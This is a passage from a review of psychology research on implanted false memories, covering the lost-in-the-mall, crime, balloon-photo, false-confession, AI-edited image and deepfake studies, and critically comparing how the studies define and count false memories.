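In the first experiment, 22 Jewish and 29 Catholic high school students heard descriptions of three true events and two false ones, all said to have happened when they were eight. One false event involved a Jewish ritual and the other a Catholic ritual. Seven Catholics and no Jews remembered only the Catholic event, while three Jews and one Catholic remembered only the Jewish one. Two students remembered both. The design is good because everyone heard the same two false stories, each likely for one group and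 unlikely for the other. Still, a Catholic student has probably attended many Catholic ceremonies, so some of the seven could have been recalling a real one and attaching the false details to it.

The second experiment, with 20 people, used the mall story and a story about receiving an enema as a child. The interviewers treated both as true. Hart and Schooler (2006) report in *Increasing Belief in the Experience of an Invasive Procedure That Never Happened* that 15% of the participants remembered getting lost and none remembered the enema.

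A sample of 20 is too small to show that nobody can plant an implausible memory, though people often cite this zero as evidence of that. The 15% who remembered the other story were only three people. If the two stories were equally convincing, three people who each remembered only one of them would all remember the same one a quarter of the time. A result of none in 20 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

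The two stories differ in more than plausibility. Hart and Schooler point out that most people have a clear idea of what happens when someone gets lost, from books and films if not from experience, whereas few know what an enema involves. A participant might therefore find the enema possible and still have nothing to build a picture from. *If it happened I would remember it*, an article on how children and adults reject false events, adds memorability as a factor. People who think they could not have forgotten an event can take having no memory of it as evidence that it didn't happen. Embarrassment may also keep people from saying that they remember an enema. Some people in the mall condition may really have got lost, as the 63 exclusions in Ireland suggest.

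These explanations lead to different predictions about which false claims would succeed. If plausibility is what matters, a credible source could make an odd claim acceptable. If people need a picture of how the event goes, the source could supply one. Hart and Schooler treated plausibility and familiarity as separate possible causes in their experiments, and they increased people's belief that they had undergone an invasive procedure that never took place, though believing this is a smaller step than remembering it.

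A 1999 study of children gives the original finding some support. As Szojka and colleagues describe it, Pezdek and Hodge tried the mall and enema stories on children aged 5 to 12. Most remembered neither event, but those who did remember one were far more likely to remember the mall. The same confounds apply, since children also know more about getting lost than about enemas.

### False memories of committing a crime

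*Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (Shaw and Porter, 2015) provided the strongest apparent evidence against a plausibility limit. Shaw and Porter tried to persuade Canadian students that, between the ages of 11 and 14, they had committed a crime that brought them into contact with the police.

The researchers sent questionnaires to the students' caregivers and selected students whose caregivers reported no contact with the police. Sixty took part. The researchers told 30 of them that they had committed theft, assault or assault with a weapon, and the other 30 that they had hurt themselves in an accident, been attacked by a dog or lost a large sum of money. Each student had three interviews of about 40 minutes, a week apart, about one true event and one false one.

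The pressure was much heavier than in the mall studies. Julia Shaw conducted every interview herself, following a script based on research into false confessions:

- She mixed true details into the false story, such as the city the student had lived in and the name of a friend from that time.
- When students remembered nothing, as all of them did at first, she looked disappointed but sympathetic and told them that most people can recover lost memories if they try hard enough.
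- She led them through picturing the scene and asked them to practise this at home every night.
- If they asked whether a detail was right, she told them that it sounded like what their parents had described, but that the details had to come from them.
- She left long silences, which students often filled with more details, and kept a shelf of books about memory in view.

Shaw and Porter classified 21 of the 30 students in the crime group (70%) and 23 of the 30 in the other group (77%) as having a false memory, so the criminal stories produced false memories about as often as the others. Students with a false memory of a crime gave an average of 72 details about it. But they rated their confidence in the memory at 2.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for their true memory, and its vividness at 2.7, compared with 4.7.

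To count as having a false memory, a student had to meet six criteria:

1. They indicated in the last interview that they remembered the event, by reporting details about it.
2. They included the false information from the interviewer, at least about the place and the friend.
3. They gave a basic account of what happened, with at least ten details.
4. They had not recalled the event immediately when they first heard of it.
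5. They had not talked to their caregivers about the questionnaire.
6. At debriefing they said yes when asked whether they had believed that they had forgotten the event and that it actually happened.

Shaw and Porter called this definition very conservative because there are so many ways to fail it. But a person could pass all six tests without remembering anything. The sixth test is about belief, and someone who believes that an event happened but that they have forgotten it seems to have no memory of it. The other tests mostly count details, which people can guess.

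Kimberley Wade and colleagues, including Pezdek, centred their criticism on this. *Psychologists clash over how easy it is to implant false memories* (Oxenham, 2018) reports an example from Wade. Someone says that his classmate was probably wearing a red T-shirt, because the classmate wore it a lot, and that the event must have happened on his own street, near his house. Shaw and Porter's method would count this as six details, even if he then said that he could imagine the scene but did not remember it at all.

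Wade's team had new judges re-code the transcripts. Using Shaw and Porter's own criteria, the judges got the same 70%. Using a scheme that separates memories from images and beliefs, they found that nine of the 30 students in the crime group (30%) had a false memory and another 13 (43%) had pictured the event without appearing to remember it. Under a second scheme, about 26% had memories and 43% accepted the event but did not remember it. The team then showed some of the transcripts to more than 300 people online and asked how confident they were, from 0 to 100, that the speaker was remembering. For accounts classified as memories under every scheme, the average was 66 in one experiment and 52 in another. For accounts that only Shaw and Porter had classified as memories, the averages were 17 and 22.

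Shaw replied that she had coded the data differently on purpose. Her research concerned false confessions, and psychologists who study those group people who believe they committed a crime with people who remember committing it. She also argued that because researchers often say observers cannot tell true memories from false ones, they should not rely on observers to identify false memories. According to her, only the participants know whether they are remembering.

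The point about observers is weaker than it looks, because the judges already knew the event was false and only had to decide whether a speaker seemed to be remembering or guessing. That is a different and easier task than telling true memories from false ones. Her argument that participants know best is good, but it does not justify the 70% figure, because when Murphy and colleagues asked their own participants directly, the rate of false memories fell from 35% to 14%.

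Her argument is stronger for confessions, since belief alone can be enough for a suspect to sign one. If believers count too, the two sides hardly disagree, because around 70% of participants either remembered or accepted the crime under every coding. In the Irish study, 66% remembered or believed that they had got lost. The two studies counted belief differently, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but in both, belief without memory was much more common than memory.

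Even the lower figures come from one group of 30 students and one interviewer. Shaw and Porter acknowledge that she was well trained in police interview tactics and that she was extraverted, a trait earlier research had linked to success at planting memories. They also point out that the students risked nothing by confessing. Some may have said at debriefing, out of politeness, that they had believed the story. Oxenham reports that two researchers checking published statistics found a series of errors in the article. Shaw prepared a correction, and the errors did not change the main result.

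### Paul Ingram

In all these experiments, interviewers kept to a script and stopped after two or three sessions. The investigators who questioned Paul Ingram could adapt their approach to his answers, and they continued for months.

Ingram was a senior officer in the sheriff's department of Thurston County, Washington. In 1988 his two daughters accused him of sexually abusing them. He told detectives he could not remember abusing them, but that his daughters would not lie. The detectives, a psychologist and his pastor encouraged him to think he had buried the memories and that they would return. Ingram, who was deeply religious, prayed, tried to visualize the scenes, and described what he pictured. His confessions grew to include satanic rituals, for which the police found no physical evidence.

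The prosecution brought in Richard Ofshe, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied how groups and interrogators influence people. Ofshe suspected that Ingram was producing memories on request. To test this, he falsely told Ingram that a son and a daughter had accused him of making them have sex with each other while he watched. By Ofshe's account, Ingram at first remembered nothing. Ofshe told him to keep praying and picturing the scene, and Ingram soon returned with a written confession several pages long, including dialogue. When Ofshe told him that the accusation was invented, Ingram insisted that his memory was real. He pleaded guilty to rape in 1989 and later tried unsuccessfully to withdraw the plea.

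The test shows that Ingram could come to describe, and apparently believe in, a scene that Ofshe had made up. It doesn't settle whether Ingram abused his daughters, which remains in dispute. Nor does it show how often this kind of pressure works. People know about Ingram because he confessed, and there is no count of the suspects who faced months of similar questioning and kept saying they remembered nothing, so no rate can be calculated. The case also has no baseline. Ingram had already accepted that he might have committed terrible acts and forgotten them, and the invented charge resembled the ones he had confessed to. Someone without that history might have dismissed it at once. The length of the questioning, the prayer, Ingram's trust in his pastor and fellow officers, and his own suggestibility all acted on him together, so their effects can't be separated.

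## Experiments with doctored photographs, video and other false evidence

The evidence is mixed on whether doctored photographs mislead people more often than stories do, and in some experiments a few written words worked as well or better. Photographs might be expected to mislead more often because many people treat them as proof, whereas participants in the mall experiments had only a relative's word that the false event took place. A photograph also supplies faces and a setting that someone trying to remember would otherwise have to imagine.

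### A balloon ride that never took place

In 2002 Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry, Don Read and Stephen Lindsay ran the first implantation study with doctored photographs, on 20 students in New Zealand. A relative of each student supplied childhood photographs and confirmed that the student had never been up in a hot air balloon. The researchers used Photoshop to cut the child and at least one family member out of real photographs and paste them into the basket of a balloon.

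In three interviews over one to two weeks, each student was asked about three genuine photographs and the fake one. If a student remembered nothing about a picture, the interviewer asked them to close their eyes and imagine being back in the scene. For the balloon, that meant picturing who was with them, what the weather was like and what they could see over the side of the basket. Students also took the pictures home and tried to remember more each night.

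By the last interview, 10 of the 20 students (50%) had what the researchers called a clear or partial false memory. The students also rated their confidence that each event had happened.

| Category | Students | Average confidence that the ride happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clear false memory | 4 | 67% |
| Partial false memory | 6 | 25% |
| Trying to recall | 5 | 20% |
| No memory | 5 | 0% |

Only the four students in the top row reported remembering the ride itself. The six with partial memories added details, such as how they felt or who was there, but did not say they remembered being in the balloon. They were hardly more confident than the students who were still trying to recall something. By a strict definition, four of the 20 students (20%) formed a false memory of the event. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

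Some accounts were detailed. *Time to rewrite your autobiography?* (Wade and Laney, 2008) quotes a participant who was "pretty certain" that the ride took place at the local school, cost about ten dollars and went up some 20 metres, and that their mother took the photograph from the ground. The participant dated the ride to the first year after primary school, at about age 11, although the researchers had asked for photographs of children aged four to eight.

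None of the students remembered the ride when they first saw the picture. By the end of that interview, after the imagination exercise, seven remembered it clearly or partially. Every student saw the photograph and did the exercise, so the study can't show how much each contributed. But fewer than 30% of the students' statements about the ride contained anything visible in the photograph. Students often said that the ride must have happened because there was a photograph of it. The picture seems to have mainly convinced them that the ride had happened, and they seem to have built most of the memory themselves.

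Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the study in Scandinavia (*Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*), and nearly half of their participants claimed to remember the fake event. The result is therefore not limited to one laboratory, but it leaves open whether a photograph convinces people more than a story does.

### A photograph against 45 words

In 2005, Garry and Wade gave some people the doctored balloon photograph and others a written description of the same ride, about 45 words long, and asked everyone to try to remember the ride over a week. The description produced more false memories than the photograph.

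In *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues restate their explanation that a description leaves people free to imagine the details. Someone who reads that they went up in a balloon with their father can picture any balloon, any field and any weather, and will tend to fill in the rest with places and people they know. These familiar details come to mind easily, and people often take that ease as a sign that they have met something before. A photograph shows what the balloon looked like and who was in it, so there is less to invent. It also contains more details that could be wrong. A student might recognize the picture of their father from another photograph and realize that the image is fake.

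Wade and colleagues later gave 53 people both the photograph and the description. One group got the description at the first interview and the photograph a few days later, and the other group got them in reverse order. By the end, more people in the description-first group reported false images or memories of the ride. The published statistics imply 20 of 27 people (74%), compared with 12 of 26 (46%) in the photo-first group. These figures include people who pictured the ride without claiming to remember it.

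This experiment supports only part of the 2005 result. The first interview allowed a clean comparison of words with pictures because each group had seen only one kind of evidence, and the description did not have its earlier advantage. Wade and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The 2005 description named the person's home town, and such personal details can encourage false memories. The earlier booklets also mixed photographs with descriptions, and the contrast may have made the descriptions seem easier to take in. The advantage of words seems to depend on how the experimenters present them.

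The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that a picture's details help people reject it. Thirteen people in the description-first group noticed that the photograph did not match what they had imagined. One had pictured a shorter basket, and another had expected fewer people in it. Six of the 13 still ended up with a false memory, and three more reported images. Once they believed in the ride, they seem to have treated the mismatch as an error in their memory. Wrong details may protect only people who notice them before they are convinced.

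Belief was again more common than memory. Judges who read the transcripts thought 83% of the 53 people believed at least moderately that the ride had happened, while about 60% reported images or memories of it. Among those who reported neither, belief was stronger in the group that had read the description first.

Every participant in this experiment saw the photograph at some point, so it does not show whether adding the photograph to the description later had any effect. Other comparisons also show no clear advantage for doctored photographs. Scoboria and colleagues pooled eight implantation studies and found that 46% of people formed false memories when the suggestion included personal details and an imagination exercise but no photograph of the event. *When Photographs Create False Memories*, a 2005 review, concludes that photographs sometimes increase false memories and sometimes reduce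 them.

### A genuine photograph beside a false story

A photograph can also accompany a false story without showing the event. In *True Photographs and False Memories*, Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues asked 45 Canadian students to remember three events from primary school. Parents had supplied two true events. In the third, which was invented, the student and a friend slid Slime, a brightly coloured toy jelly, into the teacher's desk when they were about six or seven, and the teacher made them sit facing a wall for half an hour. All the students heard the story with their own name and their teacher's name in it. The researchers also gave 23 of them, chosen at random, the real class photograph from that year.

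Participants had two interviews and a telephone call over a week. Two judges then read the transcripts without knowing who had received a photograph.

| | Story only (22 students) | Story and class photograph (23 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Memories of the prank | 23% | 65% |
| Images but no memories | 23% | 13% |
| Neither | 55% | 22% |

The photograph raised the rate of false memories by 42 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 26 points either way because the groups were small. The comparison is better evidence than the balloon studies that a picture adds something, because both groups heard the same story and went through the same interviews. However, the class photograph was genuine and contained no evidence about the prank.

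Lindsay and colleagues suggest three ways the photograph could have helped produce false memories. It may have made the story seem better supported. Students could look at their classmates' faces and wonder which friend had been their accomplice. The teacher's real face could also have later blended with an imagined scene, making the scene feel like a memory. Extra effort is an unlikely explanation, because students with the photograph reported working on the memory about as often as the others did.

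The class photograph and balloon photograph results suggest that a picture adds most when it helps people imagine an event without showing it. A doctored picture of the child holding the Slime might have worked less well than the ordinary class photograph. None of these experiments tested this, and Lindsay and colleagues warn that their result may not apply even to other harmless childhood events.

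Students whom the judges placed in the "memories" group also rated their experience of remembering the prank about as highly as that of remembering true events. In the Irish mall study, by contrast, fewer than half of the people coded as having a false memory said they remembered the event. Students judged to have only images gave ratings close to those of students with neither images nor memories, and Lindsay and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should not count such images as false memories. By that reasoning, 20% would be a better figure for the balloon study than 50%.

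At debriefing, 42 of the 45 students correctly picked the prank as the false event. They could easily work this out because most of the experiment had been about it, but several who picked it were surprised to be right. One said, "No way! I remember it! That is so weird!"

Later research finds a similar effect for claims that people consider only briefly. *Nonprobative photos rapidly lead people to believe claims* reports that photographs that prove nothing can make people more likely to believe statements about their own and other people's pasts, apparently by helping related thoughts and images come to mind. Similarly, an accurate screenshot beside a false statement about a piece of software might make people more likely to believe the statement.

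### False evidence about something a person has just done

An adult who can't remember a balloon ride at age six has little reason to think it didn't happen. It should be harder to mislead people about what they did earlier the same day. Research on false confessions has tested this, and has measured separately whether people will sign a statement and whether they believe it.

In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel asked students to type letters that another student read aloud at either a fast or a slow pace. The experimenter warned the typists not to touch the ALT key, because pressing it would crash the computer. After a minute the computer stopped working, and the experimenter falsely accused the typist of pressing the key. The student reading the letters secretly worked for the experimenters. In half of the sessions she said she had seen the typist hit the key, and in the other half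 she said she had seen nothing.

Kassin and Kiechel then measured three things:

- **Signing.** The experimenter asked the typist to sign a confession.
- **Believing.** Outside the laboratory, a waiting student, also working for the experimenters, asked the typist what had happened. Typists who said that they had hit the wrong key, without adding that they had only been accused of it, counted as believing it.
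- **Inventing details.** The experimenter asked the typist to go back over the session and say how and when they had pressed the key.

Most typists signed, far fewer told the waiting student that they had done it, and fewer still came up with details. The false witness increased all three, especially among the fast typists. Some slow typists signed without a witness, but none of them seemed to believe they were guilty. If the researchers had counted only signatures, they would have greatly overestimated how many people had changed their minds.

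The typists who believed they had hit the key had good reason to, because hardly anyone remembers each key they press while typing fast, so they had no memory that contradicted the witness. Most of them seem to have formed a false belief by inferring that they must have hit it. Only the few who described how it happened showed any sign of a false memory.

Robert Nash and Wade used video instead of a witness as the false evidence in experiments published in 2009. According to Wade and Laney, participants answered general-knowledge questions on a computer and bet pretend money on each answer. A green tick meant that they should take money from the "bank", and a red cross meant that they should pay some back. The researchers filmed them. When the participants returned two hours later, the experimenter accused them of taking money when they should have paid it back. The experimenter only told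 half of them that a video proved it. The other half watched real film of themselves correctly taking their winnings, but the researchers had digitally replaced the green tick with a red cross.

Across two studies, almost everyone who watched the doctored video confessed. More than 70% then told someone secretly working for the researchers that they had made the mistake, which Wade and Laney take as a sign that they really believed it. In their paper on the experiments, Nash and Wade reported that people who saw the video confessed with less resistance, and were more likely to believe they were guilty, than people who were only told it existed.

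Here the doctored video had more effect than words alone, but the words differed from those in the balloon studies. A written description of a balloon ride gives people a scene to imagine, while being told that a video exists gives them only a claim about evidence they have not seen, which they can doubt. The doctored video also showed something that participants really had done many times. Only a mark on a screen was false, and few people would remember which mark had followed one particular answer.

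Everyone accused either saw the video or heard about it, so there is no baseline for how many people would confess to an accusation alone. The money was pretend, and the offence could pass for a slip. Almost everyone confessed, so the confession rates cannot show how much stronger one kind of evidence is than another. Some of the 70% may still have had doubts, because "I made a mistake" is an easy way to describe an awkward meeting to a stranger.

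In 2010 Wade, Sarah Green and Nash used doctored video to get people to accuse somebody else. Participants did the gambling task next to a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The researchers later said the partner had cheated and asked participants to sign a statement that they had seen it happen, but only if they were sure. People who had watched a doctored video of the partner cheating were much more likely to sign than people who had only heard that such a video existed or had heard of no video.

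Signing this statement should be harder than signing a confession, because it claims that the person saw the cheating themselves. The signature still doesn't show what they thought they were saying. One participant may have come to picture the partner taking the money, while another may have had no memory of seeing it but decided that the video proved the cheating and that signing was right. The partner would face the same accusation either way. Similarly, an employee might confirm having watched a test succeed after seeing a recording of it. The company might then count the recording and the employee's statement as two separate confirmations, although the statement only repeats the recording's evidence.

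Other experiments that Wade and Laney describe used a written profile as false evidence instead of a picture. People filled in questionnaires about food and personality. Researchers later gave them a profile, supposedly produced by a sophisticated computer program, with the false result that they had once been ill as a child after eating hard-boiled eggs. No program had analyzed their answers, and everyone in the same group received the same profile. Wade and Laney report that about half of the people who received the false profile formed false memories. Many also said they liked hard-boiled eggs less and wanted to eat them less in future.

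Researchers assessed these memories mainly by questionnaire, which makes it harder than in an interview to tell whether somebody remembers an event or only accepts that it happened. They did test whether people were just trying to please them. In one experiment, participants received a false profile saying that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it. The researchers also planted hints that the study was really about obesity. Almost half of the participants believed this, and only 8% worked out that it was about false memories. Even so, 40% of those given the false profile accepted the asparagus story, about the same as in earlier experiments. If people had mainly been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the hints about obesity should have lowered the rate.

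### Doctored pictures of public events

People know most public events only from pictures and reports, so they have no experience of their own to compare with a fake. In 2007 Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Loftus showed Italian adults either original or doctored photographs of two protests. The researchers had added large crowds on both sides of the road to the well-known 1989 picture of a man standing in front of a line of tanks near Tiananmen Square in Beijing. They had added riot police and a masked protester to a picture of a peaceful demonstration in Rome in 2003 against the war in Iraq.

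Compared with groups who saw the original photographs, people who saw the doctored picture of crowds at the Beijing protest thought that more people had taken part. Those who saw the doctored picture of Rome remembered that demonstration as more violent and said they were less inclined to join a protest in future. These answers may not have been memories, however. Somebody who had never thought about how many people were present might have estimated the number from the picture.

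In 2013, Steven Frenda, Loftus and colleagues showed each of several thousand readers of the online magazine *Slate* some real political events and one invented event with a doctored photograph. One of the fakes showed President Barack Obama shaking hands with President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad of Iran. Another had President George W. Bush relaxing with a baseball player while Hurricane Katrina was flooding New Orleans. Many readers said they remembered the false event. Conservatives were more likely to remember the handshake, and liberals the scene with Bush. People seem to accept a false event more easily when it fits their opinion of the person in it, much as the Catholic students in Pezdek's experiment more often remembered the Catholic ritual.

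Because these false events came with pictures, the results don't show how much the pictures contributed. Strange, Garry and colleagues (2011), in *Photographs cause false memories for the news*, tested this by showing 98 students false headlines with and without genuine photographs. The students read 40 headlines, each for four seconds, and said whether they remembered first hearing about the event, knew about it without remembering how, or neither. Two headlines were false, one about British Prime Minister Tony Blair being under fire for a failed rescue attempt in Baghdad and the other about Saddam Hussein surviving an assassination attempt in prison. Half of the time, a false headline appeared with photographs of the person or of a related scene, such as Blair speaking in Parliament.

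Five students claimed to remember a false headline shown without a photograph, and the published statistics imply that about 21 claimed to remember one shown with a photograph. Both figures are out of roughly 97 students, so the photographs added around 16 percentage points. They also increased claims to remember true headlines, from 27% to 45%. Strange and colleagues point out that some of these may be false memories too, since a photograph could lead someone who had forgotten how they heard the news to imagine it.

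The photographs had no reliable effect on whether students said that they *knew* about the false events. Without a photograph, 29% said so, and with one, 39% did, a difference that chance could explain. A plausible headline was therefore enough to give more than a quarter of the students a false belief. The photographs mainly led some students who would otherwise have been unsure, or only believed, to say that they remembered the event. This took less than 12 seconds per headline, with no interviews and hardly any social pressure.

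Photographs can also affect what people remember reading. Garry, Strange and colleagues (*Photographs can distort memory for the news*, 2007) asked people to act as newspaper editors, correcting typing errors in three articles and marking where a photograph should go. One article described the effects of a hurricane on a coastal area. A picture of the damage led some people to remember reading about injuries that the article had never mentioned. Like evaluators of AI, the participants were looking for errors, but they were checking spelling, and the false detail came from their own inference from the picture.

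### Images and video edited with AI

Wade and her colleagues made each balloon photograph by hand for one person. Anyone can now make such changes in seconds with an image generator, and some phones alter photographs automatically. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of AI edits on 200 people in the United States, in four groups of 50.

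1. Everyone looked through the same 24 images for two minutes, or about five seconds per image. They included private photographs, news pictures and documentary pictures.
2. They played the video game Pac-Man for two minutes.
3. They then saw a second set, which differed between the groups. One group saw the original images again, and another saw a set in which AI had altered 12 of the 24. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, made from either the original images or the altered set.
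4. They answered 24 questions about the *original* images, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence. Each question came with a copy of the image in which the researchers had covered the relevant detail.

The alterations included changing a person's expression or ethnicity, adding a military vehicle, and removing signs of melting ice. For the 12 images that AI had altered in some groups, Pataranutaporn and colleagues give these results:

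| What people saw second | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 18.9% | 66.2% |
| AI videos of the original images | 23.7% | 58.2% |
| AI-edited images | 31.4% | 53.9% |
| AI videos of the edited images | 38.7% | 43.8% |

The remaining answers were "unsure". The bottom group gave 2.05 times as many false answers as the top group, which is the figure highlighted in the paper's summary. False answers rose from 2.3 out of 12 to 4.6, so the AI videos of edited images caused between two and three additional mistakes per person, an increase of about 20 percentage points.

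Most of the increase came from the edits. Turning unaltered images into video raised false answers by only five points, which could be due to chance. Turning the edited images into video added seven points, which could also be due to chance, but it reliably reduced correct answers. Changes to people misled viewers most often, with 45% false answers in the last group and 19% in the first. Changes to settings, such as the time of day, produced the largest relative increase, from about 10% to 33%.

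People who saw the AI videos of edited images were also more confident in their false answers. They rated their confidence at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.5 among people who saw only the originals. Neither scepticism towards official information and the media nor familiarity with AI filters reliably protected people. Younger people made slightly more errors.

The test that Pataranutaporn and colleagues used can't distinguish false memories from guesses, although they call every wrong answer a false memory. As in the stop-sign experiments, people who never noticed a detail may have guessed it from the later version. The AI study didn't use McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test or ask people where each detail came from. People's higher confidence doesn't show that they remembered a detail, because they could also be more confident in one they had worked out.

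The pictures were labeled as enhanced by AI, and the instructions had told participants that they would see "filtered" versions. Participants still made more mistakes, so the label did not prevent the effect. The study doesn't show whether the label reduced the effect, because no group saw the edited pictures without it. The word "enhanced" also understates an edit that adds a military vehicle to an image.

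Nobody in this study read a written account of the changes, so it cannot show whether AI images mislead people more than words would. In 2023 Gillian Murphy, who also led the Irish mall replication, and her colleagues compared deepfakes with written descriptions. Deepfakes are videos or recordings, usually made with AI, that show people doing or saying things they never did. The researchers showed people deepfake clips of film remakes that do not exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith in the lead role. Many viewers said they remembered the remake, and some thought it was better than the original. But people who only read a short description of the remake were about as likely to say they remembered it as people who watched the clip.

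A film remake is easy to believe in because studios make them often and being wrong about one has no consequences. The clip may have added little because the description was already convincing. A video might add more when the claim is hard to believe or the viewer has a reason to ask for proof, as in the gambling experiments, where people who saw the doctored film were more easily persuaded than people who had only heard about it.

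## Re-analyses that dispute how many people formed false memories

Published rates from implantation studies range from 0%, for Pezdek's enema story, to 77%, for Shaw and Porter's non-criminal stories. Several teams have tried to find a better figure by re-reading the original transcripts or by gathering published results under one definition. Their estimates also differ widely. Two teams that read the same Irish transcripts estimated 35% and 4%.

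### Why the published rates cannot be averaged

An average is only useful if every study counted the same thing. Scoboria and colleagues listed the definitions that researchers had used, and these varied a great deal:

- Loftus and Pickrell counted speculation as a partial memory.
- Pezdek, Finger and Hodge counted anyone who recalled specific details that the description had not contained.
- Heaps and Nash (2001) asked participants how much of the event they remembered, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). They counted everyone who answered 1 or more, as long as the parents could not confirm what the person remembered.
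- Strange, Wade and Hayne (2008) required a claim to remember and at least two specific details.

Two studies can therefore report nearly the same rate but count different things. Loftus and Pickrell's 25% includes partial memories. Porter, Yuille and Lehman (1999) suggested more serious events, such as an animal attack, to 77 students. According to Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, 26% formed a complete memory and another 30% a partial one. Including partial memories raises Porter's rate to 56%, but even that isn't comparable with Loftus and Pickrell's 25%, because the two teams defined a partial memory differently.

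Another source of variation is how laboratories settled disagreements between judges. Some chose the more cautious category, and others had the judges discuss the transcript until they agreed. Procedures differed as well. Pezdek's rate of zero, for example, came from interviews by a sibling of the participant, while most other teams used trained researchers.

A meta-analysis written for forensic psychologists nevertheless combined 30 studies and put the chance of implanting a false memory at about 50%. Its effect size for the study about slime in the teacher's desk corresponds to 62%, or 28 of the 45 students. But the judges classified only 20 students as having memories. The other eight had images without memories, which Lindsay and colleagues had argued against counting. The 50% therefore includes both memories and images without memories, in proportions that vary from study to study.

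### One coding scheme for 423 transcripts

Scoboria and colleagues did a slower kind of analysis, which they call a mega-analysis. It uses the data on each participant instead of the summary results that a meta-analysis combines. They asked researchers in four countries for transcripts of the final interviews about the false event, so that the same judges could apply the same rules to all of them.

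Transcripts from four published studies no longer existed, including those of Loftus and Pickrell and of Porter's team. Those four had reported false memory rates between 20% and 56%, averaging 39.5%. Transcripts from the other eight covered 423 people, nearly all university students. More than half had been asked to remember a hot air balloon ride. Others had been told that they got into trouble with a teacher, or that they spilled a bowl of punch on the bride's parents at a wedding.

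Judges rated seven features of each transcript:

1. whether the person said they remembered the event
2. how far they accepted the suggested details
3. how much they added to the suggestion
4. whether they described sights, sounds or other sensory images
5. how well the account held together as a story
6. how much emotion it contained
7. whether they avoided saying, at the end, that they had no memory of it

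A separate pair of judges rated each feature, so an impression of someone's imagery could not influence the rating of their story's coherence. On most features the two judges gave the same rating at least three-quarters of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. That figure includes agreement by chance, while the Irish judges' score of 0.60 corrects for it, so the two can't be compared.

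The final categories depend on only four of the seven features: acceptance, added detail, imagery and the absence of a denial. Scoboria and colleagues used the others mainly to check that the categories made sense.

| Category | What the judges found | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust false memory | High acceptance, with at least moderate added detail and imagery | 47 | 11.1% |
| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, with at least moderate added detail and imagery | 46 | 10.8% |
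| Partial false memory | At least moderate acceptance, with some added detail and imagery | 36 | 8.5% |
| Accepted only | Some acceptance, but not enough of the other features | 97 | 23.0% |
| Rejected | Vivid images, but the person said they had no memory of the event | 44 | 10.4% |
| None | No acceptance and no memory | 153 | 36.2% |

The top three rows add up to the paper's main result, that about 30% of participants formed a false memory. Adding the people who accepted the event but didn't form a false memory of it gives 53%.

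The partial memories are the weakest part of the 30%. Of the 93 people in the full and robust groups, 85 clearly said that they remembered the event, compared with 13 of the 36 in the partial group. When participants rated themselves on a scale from merely knowing that something happened to remembering it, people with full or robust memories scored 1.29 standard deviations above those with no memory. The partial and accepted-only groups together scored only 0.38 above. Leaving out the partial memories lowers the rate to 22%, the figure that Drouin and colleagues quote from the same paper.

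The 44 people in the "rejected" row gave detailed accounts, and the judges rated their images about as vivid as those of people with partial memories. At the end, however, they said they did not remember the event. If they had not said so, the false memory rate could have been as high as 41%. An interviewer who never asks people directly whether they remember an event will mistake some imagined scenes for memories.

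This is the best single estimate for implantation studies as a group because it applies the same rules to all 423 people. However, Scoboria and colleagues set the boundaries between categories after seeing how the ratings were distributed. Each of the eight studies had at least one of them as an author, so no outside researcher checked the scheme. They included only published studies, and journals may be less likely to publish failures to implant a memory. But they also kept every participant, including those in control conditions and in conditions meant to discourage false memories, so they warn against reading their percentages as a limit on how many people can be misled.

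### Procedures that went with higher rates

The eight studies used different techniques, so Scoboria and colleagues could compare false-memory rates with and without each technique. These rates combine partial, full and robust memories.

| Technique | Rate with it | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details in the story, such as a real teacher's name | 39.6% of 174 people | 24.0% of 249 |
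| Guided imagining of the event | 37.3% of 265 | 19.0% of 158 |
| A doctored photograph of the event | 25.9% of 170 | 33.6% of 253 |
| Personal details and guided imagining, with no photograph of the event | 46.1% of 89 | 26.3% of 334 |

These differences are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned the 423 people to a technique. Each technique came with a particular story, laboratory and interviewer. This is clearest for the doctored photographs, which all showed a balloon ride, usually in the same or a similar picture. If students find a balloon ride harder to believe than trouble with a teacher, the photographs would appear to lower the rate of false memories even if they had no effect. The gap of eight percentage points is also small enough that the true difference could be close to zero.

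The techniques also overlap. People who heard personal details often did guided imagining too, so part of the apparent effect of one may be due to the other. The gap for the combination is about 20 points, hardly more than the 18 points for imagining alone. The comparison group in the last row includes many people who received one or two of the techniques, so the gap is smaller than it would be against people who received none.

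Experiments that varied a single technique support two of the four rows. Desjardins and Scoboria (2007) found more false memories when the story included personal details. In Hyman and Pentland's wedding experiment (1996), about 38% of students who pictured the spilled punch during the interview formed a full or partial false memory, compared with about 12% of those who only thought about it quietly. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but it is about as large as the one in the pooled data.

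### How strongly people believed the event

Scoboria and colleagues also had belief ratings from 116 people in two of the studies. At the end of the procedure, these people rated how strongly they believed that the false event had happened, from 1 to 8. The average was 4.71, just above the midpoint of 4.5, but the ratings varied widely. Half of the group gave a rating above the midpoint, and 28% gave the highest rating.

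Belief in the event did not differ reliably between the memory categories. People with no memory of the event believed in it about as strongly as people with a robust memory. With 116 people spread over six categories, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, the finding fits the Irish result that many people accept an event without remembering it. Belief was rated only after the procedure, so the ratings cannot show how much the suggestion raised it.

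Scoboria and colleagues cite a separate mega-analysis by Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015), which combined eight studies of false suggestions about childhood food experiences, with 1,369 participants. It found that once people believed strongly enough that the event had happened, remembering it made no further difference to the behavioural measures.

### The 15% estimate

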